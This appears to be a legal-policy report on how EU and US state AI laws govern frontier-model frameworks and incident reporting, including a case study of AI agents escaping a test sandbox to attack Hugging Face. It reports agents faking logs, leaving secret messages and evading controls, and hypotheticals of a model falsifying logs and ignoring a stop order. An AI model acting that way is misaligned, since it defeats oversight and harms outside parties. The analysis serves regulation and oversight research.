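Some of the paperwork overlaps. The Code requires C to assess each year whether it has followed its framework, and to identify any departures and the reasons for them. The Illinois auditor must report similar information, so C can provide its own assessment as a starting point. The Code also lets third-party auditors, among others, assure a company's board that its risk management works, so C can use the Illinois audit for that purpose too.

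The audit has two weaknesses. It covers only the section of the act on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could find that C complied in a year when it concealed an accident, unless C had promised in its framework to report one. The Illinois act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. C must retain an auditor every year, but the 30-day period for publication starts only when C receives the report, so the first audit of the June 2028 model could appear well into 2029.

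### Looking for a true conflict

Many requirements differ but don't conflict, because C can follow the stricter one. For example, the Code requires C to keep its technical documentation until at least June 2038, ten years after release. Illinois requires it to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that. If C withdraws the model in 2035, it must keep the audit report until 2040, so it can meet both requirements by storing everything until then.

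If a true conflict did force C to choose, the much larger European fines would give it a strong reason to obey the EU.

**Publication and confidentiality.** The states require C to publish documents that contain sensitive material, while the AI Office wants complete versions. C can satisfy both, because neither set of laws forbids what the other requires. Illinois lets C redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, as long as C describes what it removed and why, so far as it safely can. EU law requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, but that duty binds the authorities and doesn't stop C from publishing its own work. Preparing separate public and regulatory versions duplicates work.

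Illinois's rules could still conflict with European data-protection law. The Illinois law lets a company redact a document to comply with "any federal or State law" but doesn't mention foreign law. An audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, and some of them might be in Europe, where data-protection law can restrict publishing their names. C could probably remove the names anyway, because the audit clause separately allows "appropriate redactions".

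The Code contains a similar omission. A signatory may redact its model report if national security law requires it, but the Code makes no such exception for the framework. If C's framework contained classified details of a nuclear weapons test, C might be unable to comply with the Code without breaking American law. That would be a true conflict between the Code and federal secrecy rules, though not between the EU and the states. C could easily avoid it by leaving those details out, since the framework is supposed to be a high-level document.

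**A statement to one regulator can become evidence for another.** Suppose C tells the AI Office that users get past its biological safeguards in 2% of attempts, but its public card calls those safeguards "highly reliable". Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An attorney general who obtained the European report could use the 2% figure to argue that the card misled the public. The AI Office's duty of confidentiality wouldn't necessarily protect C, because a court could order C to hand over its own copy.

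The yearly review under the Code creates a similar danger. If C records that it skipped a test required by its Code framework, and its state framework promised the same test, that record is evidence that C broke state law. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but their recognition doesn't bind a state attorney general.

This is a tension, not a conflict, because C can tell the AI Office the truth and publish a card that agrees with it. Illinois also protects statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. C's lawyers may still make the European report vaguer to protect the company in America, which would leave the AI Office knowing less. But the risk that someone will compare the two documents also makes it harder for C to reassure the public while privately telling a regulator something more worrying.

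The Code requires C to keep its framework at the state of the art and to update it without undue delay when a review finds it lacking. The state laws penalise a company for departing from its published framework. These duties can conflict if C changes its practice before publishing the change. Suppose C learns that one of its tests is obsolete and replaces it the same day, but publishes the new framework four weeks later. During those weeks, C is not following its published framework. The Illinois act allows 30 days to publish a change but has no rule on whether the old or the new version binds the company in the meantime.

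C can avoid the problem by publishing the change on the day it takes effect, or by running both tests until the change is published. It could also write a procedure for urgent changes into the framework. The duties are therefore compatible, but the state penalties give C a reason to promise little in its framework. A promise to "use appropriate tests" is easier to keep than a promise to use specific ones, but the public learns much less from it.

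None of the three possible conflicts among the EU and state laws is a true conflict, partly because of the exceptions for redaction and good faith. A legislature that removed those exceptions could create one.

### A coherent set or a patchwork?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the three state laws as apparently coordinated. In this account, California's law requires transparency, New York's adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits, together forming "a coherent compliance regime". The Center also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

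Much of that view holds for C, which can use one framework and one system card in all three states. But the states divide the work less neatly than the Center suggests. California already requires incident reports, and New York and Illinois repeat most of California's duties as well as adding their own. C, for example, must send the same internal-use summary to three offices.

Critics emphasise the number of laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), published by the law firm Skadden, places the Illinois act in "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. The White House has asked Congress for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", and its AI adviser David Sacks has complained of "50 states going in 50 different directions". Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* quotes and disputes both statements. It cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies,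 which counted 276 state AI laws between 2023 and 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

For a frontier developer the number is even smaller, since only three states have laws of this kind. Opposition to these laws isn't simply partisan. Republicans co-sponsored the Illinois bill, and the state's House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The act also prevents Illinois cities from setting their own rules for frontier models, so C won't have to write a separate framework for Chicago.

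The critics have a better case about administration. C must submit its internal-use summaries through three channels, register twice, and answer to three attorneys general, who might interpret nearly identical wording differently. The cost depends on how many hours this work takes, who does it, and what the next state does. If a fourth state copied the existing template, C would have another set of filings to make but could probably keep its framework. If that state wrote its own definition of catastrophic risk, C might have to redo the underlying risk assessment.

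## When must an incident be reported, and to whom?

Developer C can prepare its frameworks, model reports and quarterly summaries months ahead, but not its incident reports. When something goes wrong, C has days, and sometimes only hours, to decide whether the law covers the event and which authorities it must notify, and its engineers may still be working out what happened.

### Critical safety incidents and serious incidents

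The states' shared definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

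Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, arguing that a government would learn little new from reports of mass death or enormous damage and would want the information sooner. This is slightly too strong, since a single bodily injury in a private warehouse is reportable and might never reach the news, but it is a fair objection to the rule on stolen weights.

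As enacted in 2024, Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for all of these and adds a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes the theft of model weights.

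The legal effect of that addition is unclear. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, the Act's definition prevails wherever the two differ, so a company could argue that a breach which causes none of the harms in the Act's definition isn't a serious incident. A signatory would struggle to make that argument because it agreed to a specific deadline for reporting such breaches, but a company that never signed the Code would have an easier time.

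The Code also uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Signatories don't have to send an incident report about one, although they may have to tell the AI Office in another way.

### When the clock starts and who must report

| Rule | Who reports | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developer | On discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Developer may amend its report |
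| New York | Frontier developer | On determining that an incident occurred, or on learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | DIGIT | Developer may amend its report |
| Illinois | Frontier developer | On learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Developer may amend its report |
| Imminent danger to life, all three states | Frontier developer | On discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority | None specified |
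| EU Code of Practice | Signatory | On becoming aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Updates at least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | Organisation that controls the personal data | On becoming aware of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Data-protection authority | Missing details can follow in phases |
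| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Organisation within the directive's scope | On becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification | National cybersecurity authority | Final report within one month |

When a deadline starts can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the act doesn't define discovery, so a company could say that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends. Governor Hochul originally proposed the same 15 days for New York, with a report required only once an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators got the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test in the negotiations over the RAISE Act.

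A reasonable-belief test depends on the facts a company has, so the company can't postpone its deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is slightly less clear, because it gives a developer 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. A company usually has a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, and its lawyers might claim that the later date counts. Illinois removed that option, and since C must report there within 72 hours of reasonable belief, it would gain nothing by delaying its New York report.

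Under the Code, the period starts when C becomes aware that its model was involved, and C must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. If a robot injures someone on 4 January but C learns only on the 12th that its model was running the robot, the 15-day period ends on 27 January. Signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so C can't just avoid finding out. The Code allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances".

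Under the GDPR and NIS2, which were not written for AI models, the duty to report often falls on the victim. HSF Kramer, a law firm, explains that the GDPR puts the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. If C's model broke into a hospital's computers and copied patient records, the hospital would have to notify the data-protection authority. C would report its model's role to the AI Office. But if a thief copied chats that C had stored for its own customers, C would normally be the controller and would have to report the breach.

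NIS2 applies whether or not an incident involves personal data. It covers organisations in certain sectors, and a developer may or may not be one of them. The hospital in the example could easily have to meet both NIS2 and GDPR deadlines.

### Three incidents on the same Monday

Suppose C has its model on the market in Europe and all three states, and discovers an incident at 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, three days after the New York and Illinois duties begin. The table shows C's deadlines for three alternative incidents, assuming C already has enough facts for a reasonable belief and sends every report on the last permitted day.

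| Deadline | Someone steals the weights; nobody is hurt | The model deceives C's controls; no outside harm | C loses control of the model; one person is injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 January, 09:00 | NIS2 warning, if C is in scope | Appropriate authority, if there is imminent danger to life | Appropriate authority, if there is imminent danger to life |
| Thursday 7 January, 09:00 | NIS2 notification, if C is in scope; GDPR notification, if the thief took personal data | New York and Illinois | New York and Illinois |
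| Saturday 9 January | AI Office | None | None |
| Tuesday 19 January | None | California | California; AI Office, if the injury is serious |
| Later | AI Office update by 6 February if unresolved, then a final report; NIS2 final report, if C is in scope | Possibly an updated EU model report | AI Office update by 16 February if unresolved, then a final report |

The Code uses "business days" for some other documents but plain "days" for incidents, so the Saturday deadline appears to be real.

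#### Stolen weights

An outsider copies the full weights of C's model. The state definition lists this act, but only when it "results in death or bodily injury", and nobody has been hurt.

C's lawyers would also have to check whether a catastrophic risk has materialised, because the state laws count intangible property and the weights may have cost more than $1 billion to produce. The theft probably doesn't qualify. C still has its own copy of the weights, so it isn't clear that C has lost the property. The damage must also arise from the model doing something on the statutory list, and here a person stole the weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes lost equity from property damage, so a fall in C's stock-market value wouldn't count there. Gluck finds the same exclusion in California.

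If the model had copied its own weights out of C's systems, the case would be harder to decide. The model might have committed theft without human oversight or evaded C's control, both of which are on the list. C would still have to decide whether losing exclusive possession of the weights amounted to a billion-dollar loss.

Under the Code, C must report by 9 January in either case. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers both accessing and copying the weights, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself.

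The 24-hour state duty doesn't fill the gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", so the event must already be a critical safety incident. The duty therefore mostly covers further danger after someone has been hurt. Suppose the thieves announce that they will use the model to attack a water system next week. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft is apparently still not a critical safety incident, and the frontier laws don't require C to warn anyone. C would almost certainly call the FBI anyway, and other laws might require it to.

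#### Deceived controls

C uses its model internally to write and run software. On Monday, an engineer finds that the model has been making false entries in its activity log so that C's monitoring software would miss some jobs the model had no permission to run. The jobs affected nobody outside C.

False log entries are clearly a deceptive technique, and C found them during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke deception. The behaviour must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model was only trying to get more processor time to finish a programming task, C could argue that the behaviour doesn't meet this requirement. That would be much harder to argue if the hidden jobs were searching for a way out of C's network. Arnold and Llerena thought this element the most difficult to satisfy when they applied the definition to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face,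 a platform for sharing AI models.

The same question affects the deadline. C might find the false entries on 4 January but lack evidence of increased risk until a test at 09:00 on 14 January. The deadline would then move to 09:00 on Sunday 17 January in New York and Illinois, and to 29 January in California. C might therefore have a reason not to run the test. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive where a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum standard for it. They also point out that officials need incident reports partly to find out whether a model's behaviour was deceptive or shows increased risk, so it makes little sense to require developers to establish this before reporting.

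Under the Code, the episode is probably a near miss. C doesn't have to send an incident report, but the Code lists near misses as an example of a reason to update a model report, if they materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. C would then have to complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office might learn about the deception weeks after New York did. If the model was still unreleased and had no model report, the AI Office might not learn about the deception at all.

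If a hidden job also gained access to the model's own weights in secure storage, however, C would have an exfiltration to report by 9 January.

#### Loss of control with one injury

A customer in Lyon uses C's model to run a robotic arm in a warehouse. A worker orders the model to stop, but it keeps the arm moving, and the arm breaks his wrist.

The state definition covers loss of control that causes "bodily injury", with no minimum severity, so even a bruise would seem to qualify. None of the three laws defines loss of control, so C might argue that it never controlled the arm and couldn't lose control of it. But the laws' definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its developer "or user", which suggests that a user's loss of control counts too.

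The definition also doesn't require the injury to happen in the United States, so officials in New York and Illinois must receive a report about the accident in Lyon by 7 January. The AI Office may have to wait until the 19th. If the worker has only a bruise, the AI Office won't receive a report, because the Code requires reports only of serious harm. A broken wrist would probably qualify as serious.

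If the worker dies of complications on 8 January, the Code's ten-day limit for deaths applies. The limit runs from the day C became aware of its model's involvement, so the deadline moves from 19 January to 14 January. The state deadlines stay the same.

The 24-hour duty depends on whether the danger continues. If someone has unplugged the arm, C can use the normal deadlines. If forty other warehouses run the same version of the model, C may have to warn an authority with jurisdiction, presumably one in France, by Tuesday morning. It would be safest for C to send the ordinary state reports as well, since the laws don't clearly let a call to the police replace them.

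### What a regulator learns from the first report

C can meet the 72-hour deadlines because the reports are short. New York's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use, all of which C could fit on one page. The hardest part is explaining why the event qualifies, because C has to take a legal position before it fully understands the facts.

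The Code requires more in the first report. C must describe the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, C's response and its recommendations to the authorities. It can leave the root-cause analysis for later, and it records anything it doesn't yet know. If several similar incidents happen close together, C can include them in the reports on the first one.

An early report can easily differ from a later one. On Thursday 7 January, C tells New York and Illinois that its model made false log entries in one project. By the 19th, it has found false entries in eleven projects over six weeks, and it tells California. C is allowed to amend the earlier reports but doesn't have to, so New York and Illinois could keep the outdated version. Both accounts were honest, but an investigator who later compared the files might suspect that C had deliberately told one state more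 than another.

C can avoid this by sending each correction to all three states on the same day. It can also send California's report on Thursday with the others, because the 15-day rule sets only a latest date. From January 2027, California's extra time will be of little use, because an event that is reportable there will also be reportable in New York and Illinois, unless the model or its developer falls outside those laws. The longer deadline will mostly help C if it wants to give California a better first account, but C would then have to reconcile two versions.

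The difference between the regimes grows over the following months. After the accident in Lyon, the AI Office receives updates at least every four weeks until C has resolved the incident, and eventually a root-cause analysis. The states may receive nothing after the first page. If the model deceives C's controls without causing a serious incident, no regime requires a root-cause report. Regulators might learn a great deal from such an event about how advanced models behave, but it could therefore produce the least documentation of the three events.

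Regulators can fill in some of the missing parts by sharing reports, but the sharing rules differ too. California's office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Illinois has a similar list, and neither list mentions foreign regulators. The state agencies in both seem to be only the state's own. New York's office has more freedom because it can send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. It can also share summaries of internal-use risk, which the sharing clauses in California and Illinois don't mention.

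Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78 of the AI Act also allows European authorities to exchange information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, the AI Office could know that someone had stolen the weights of a Californian company's model while California's own office had no report of it.

### Why the deadlines differ

Different deadlines can be reasonable, because a single deadline would be too late for some recipients or too early for others. Police and emergency services need a warning while they can still prevent harm, even if many of the details are wrong. Officials who want to know why a safeguard failed need an accurate account, which may take months.

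Arnold and Llerena accept this distinction. They expect only a small share of incidents to need a rapid response, and suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later where reporting would interfere with containing an incident. NIS2 already does this, requiring a warning within a day and a final report within a month. The Code's initial, intermediate and final reports follow the same pattern.

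The differences between the Code's deadlines also make some sense, although it may seem odd that stolen model weights require a faster report than a death. A blackout can spread, and stolen weights can pass to more people, so a regulator may still be able to limit the damage. Establishing whether a model contributed to someone's death can take longer.

This reasoning doesn't explain why California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours for the same event. Both reports contain the same few facts and go to a state office for review. The laws have a separate 24-hour rule for emergencies, so the 72-hour report isn't mainly for warning of immediate danger. A short deadline can still be useful because it makes delaying bad news harder for a company and lets officials ask questions while the evidence is fresh. But the states would probably learn more from a mandatory second report than from getting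 the first one 12 days earlier.

### What is known about reports so far

California is the only state whose reporting duty began in 2026. Developers and the public can report incidents through a confidential online portal, which Cal OES links from its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

The page doesn't give the number of reports, and outsiders can't obtain the reports under the state's public-records law. The exemption also covers summaries of internal-use risk and reports from employees, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. If a company says nothing after an accident, the public therefore has no direct way to tell whether it reported the event, decided that the law didn't apply, or ignored a duty to report.

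From 1 January 2027, the California office must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Even this report may reveal little, because only a few companies have trained models above the threshold, and readers may be able to guess which company was involved if the office describes an incident in any detail.

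## Why did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face trigger no clear duty to report?

California's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for about six months when AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had turned off some of the filters that normally block such behaviour. It intended the agents to stay in a closed environment with no internet access, but they got out. Their apparent aim in attacking Hugging Face was to find the answers to the test.

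Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to HSF Kramer, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. No physical injuries were reported.

OpenAI named two of the models involved, an unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released publicly on 9 July, two days before the attack began. The release date makes little difference in California but could matter a good deal in Europe.

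### California's four kinds of incident

The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, assuming that both models exceeded the law's compute threshold.

| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | No known access to such weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
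| Loss of control of a frontier model | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Agents falsified some of their activity logs | Possibly the "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The loss of control is obvious, but it is reportable only if it causes an injury. If the agents had instead broken into a hospital and caused one patient a minor injury, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

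Deception is the only kind that might apply. When Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might just have been using every available means to solve their task. METR published an investigation in late August. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, says METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own logs. The faked logs are hard to explain as anything but deception.

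The law also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but this exclusion probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The exclusion would cover a test of whether a model could fool its monitors when researchers told it to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, which is broader than the wording supports.

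The last requirement is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met it, because the financial harm was limited and the event fell far short of mass injury or enormous damage. They also noted that most improvements in a model's capability make its independent actions potentially more harmful, so greater hacking ability alone is weak evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk.

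There is a fair case that the attack did show a material increase in risk. About 700 agents attacked a real company with no human directing them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and described it as evidence that highly capable agents can now "work around technical controls". Those statements would make it awkward for the company to deny that the attack showed such an increase.

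The answer may depend on what one compares the risk with, which the law doesn't specify. The models were probably as dangerous on 10 July as on 14 July, so the attack didn't increase the actual risk. But it showed that the risk was much greater than most people had thought. The word "demonstrates" favours a comparison with what people had thought, though a court could disagree.

California's Office of Emergency Services decided the attack wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

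Snow was right about the first three kinds on the known facts. But METR published its findings on the faked logs about two weeks after he spoke, and they strengthen the case for the fourth. His statement also doesn't bind a court, and the Attorney General, not his office, enforces the law. OpenAI arguably had a duty to report, but its lawyers could reasonably have argued that it didn't.

### How the definition became narrower

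California legislators had narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident ten months before the attack. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September, lists the changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents. One change limited "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm".

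The analysis doesn't name the categories. They are probably stolen weights and loss of control, since both require a death or injury in the amended bill. If an earlier draft covered loss of control without requiring a death or injury, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack. If the change affected only stolen weights, the earlier draft probably wouldn't have required a report either.

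Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's analysis lists two industry groups that opposed the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three other business groups that would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

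In the same list of changes, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits, although those would have started only in 2030. They also required companies to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, rather than publish the assessments. Without that change, outsiders might have been able to read OpenAI's assessment of the danger before July.

If companies must report only actual harm, they can tell fairly easily whether the duty applies, and the state doesn't have to review a report every time a model behaves strangely in a laboratory. But this is a poor way to learn about new dangers, because a report is required only after someone has been hurt. This attack was valuable as a warning because it hadn't yet injured anyone.

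Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it offered several ways to trigger a state response, though he has an obvious interest in defending his own bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require companies to take more measures against loss of control.

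### Would New York or Illinois have caught it?

Neither state's law was in force in July. Even if they had been, the same doubts would have arisen, because their incident definitions match California's. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason.

The later laws use a reasonable-belief test, so under them OpenAI couldn't have waited for proof that the agents meant to deceive it. But it could still have argued that the attack didn't demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

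New York's law might also have missed the prototype, because the law covers only models connected to the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified if New Yorkers could use it, but the prototype wouldn't have if OpenAI built and ran it entirely outside New York, regardless of how much damage its agents did.

### Whether the EU rules cover a company's own tests

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to models already on the market. Since the model was unreleased and the test was internal, Küsters finds no clear way for the incident to reach the AI Office.

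His argument works better for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI released Sol in Europe on 9 July, the model was already on the European market when the attack began. OpenAI could reply that the version in the test had weaker safeguards than the one customers used, but that isn't a very strong reply, because the Commission's guidelines treat later changes by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The AI Office would still have to establish what part Sol played in the attack.

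The prototype might not be exempt either. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that under the Act a company can put an AI system into service "for own use". On their reading, Article 2(8) covers only what happens before deployment, whether internal or external. Under one of the Act's recitals, or introductory explanatory notes, a model also counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

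If OpenAI's engineers had already been using the prototype every day to write software, it would fall under the Act by Kwon and Casper's argument, even though no customer had used it. If OpenAI had only tested the prototype, Küsters would have the better argument, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before deployment.

HSF Kramer says an incident like this could trigger the developer's reporting duty, depending on whether the harm meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. When the firm wrote its analysis in late July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

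The known harm doesn't fit that definition well. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, and there was no known irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The damage to property seems too small. The best remaining possibility is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the agents had read Europeans' personal data, for example, a regulator could have argued that this violated the right to data protection.

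The strongest argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI had also signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, and Kwon and Casper interpret this as applying throughout a model's lifecycle, even if the company never releases it. A break-in at another company's production systems fits "serious cybersecurity breach" better than it fits anything in the state laws.

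But because the Act's definition prevails over the Code's, OpenAI could still have argued that the attack wasn't a serious incident. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, so the Commission couldn't have used them to put pressure on OpenAI in July. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that happen during testing before release.

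### Why internal models are hard to regulate

Kwon and Casper finished their analysis in January 2026, six months before the attack, and found similar problems in every regime they studied. Lawmakers have mostly treated AI models like ordinary products, which a company finishes, checks and then sells. But a developer may use an unfinished model for months in its own research, often with fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than any customer gets.

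California's and New York's laws partly cover internal use. Besides requiring regular risk summaries, they require a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". A developer could also run a model in thousands of tests and say it was still developing the model, not using it.

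Internal models can also change faster than companies must report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable. If the company considers each change too small to matter, it may have nothing to disclose until its next quarterly report, and even then the state will receive only a summary.

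The hardest problem is that regulators may not know a model exists. When a company releases a model, its customers, outside researchers and journalists soon find its faults. A model that stays inside the company usually gets no such outside scrutiny. A regulator may have the power to demand documents, but it has to know which company to ask and for what. The Hugging Face attack was unusual because the agents attacked a company that noticed them and told the public.

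European regulators may also lack detailed information about models that companies use only internally. For such a model, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the company's framework, which describes its general procedures, and not a detailed model report.

Regulators in other industries get information earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit clinical trial plans before the trials begin. Küsters adds that independent aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

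Still, it would be a mistake to require a full report on every strange event during testing. Developers turn off safeguards in some tests because they need to know the most a model can do, and heavy reporting duties might discourage them from testing thoroughly. Regulators could also receive a great many reports. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Regulators could ask for prompt reports of attacks on outsiders and periodic summaries of the rest. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

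### How the facts came out anyway

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, which was the most important step. OpenAI has said it learned of its agents' involvement only after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI couldn't have reported an attack it didn't know about, however well the law defined a reportable incident. The gap in the reporting laws therefore caused little delay in this case. Under a 72-hour rule, a state might have received a short notice about when OpenAI published its announcement.

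Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. According to HSF Kramer, the company tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial AI services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an openly downloadable model on its own servers instead.

OpenAI then disclosed its part voluntarily, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public and reported it to the police. Incidents that no victim has announced are a better test of voluntary disclosure, and a duty to report would matter most for them. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident, and Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover it either.

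Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing them and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise is useful, but it is OpenAI's own policy, which the company can change.

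Outside investigators added much of the detail. OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board. Their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

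Those limits excluded some of what Arnold and Llerena had most wanted to know in July, including whether earlier incidents should have alerted OpenAI to the danger. A one-page state incident report wouldn't have covered that either.

### California's lawsuit

Attorneys general could act without a critical safety incident. In August, a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month. At the end of September, his office announced a subpoena demanding information from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

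Bonta filed the first state lawsuit over the attacks on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two older, more general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

Under the first law, the state argues that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested its models under strict control. Under the second, it argues that the testing endangers the public. Neither claim depends on how much compute a model used or whether anyone has been injured. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI test its models safely and give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

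The state still has to prove these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The article also quotes Bonta calling the attack "one of 80 known incidents". The complaint describes these incidents as losses of control during testing, so the figure doesn't mean there were 80 attacks on outside companies.

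SB 53 might support a separate claim because it makes a large developer's published framework binding. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If the framework contained any of those policies, the state could seek a penalty without proving that a critical safety incident occurred.

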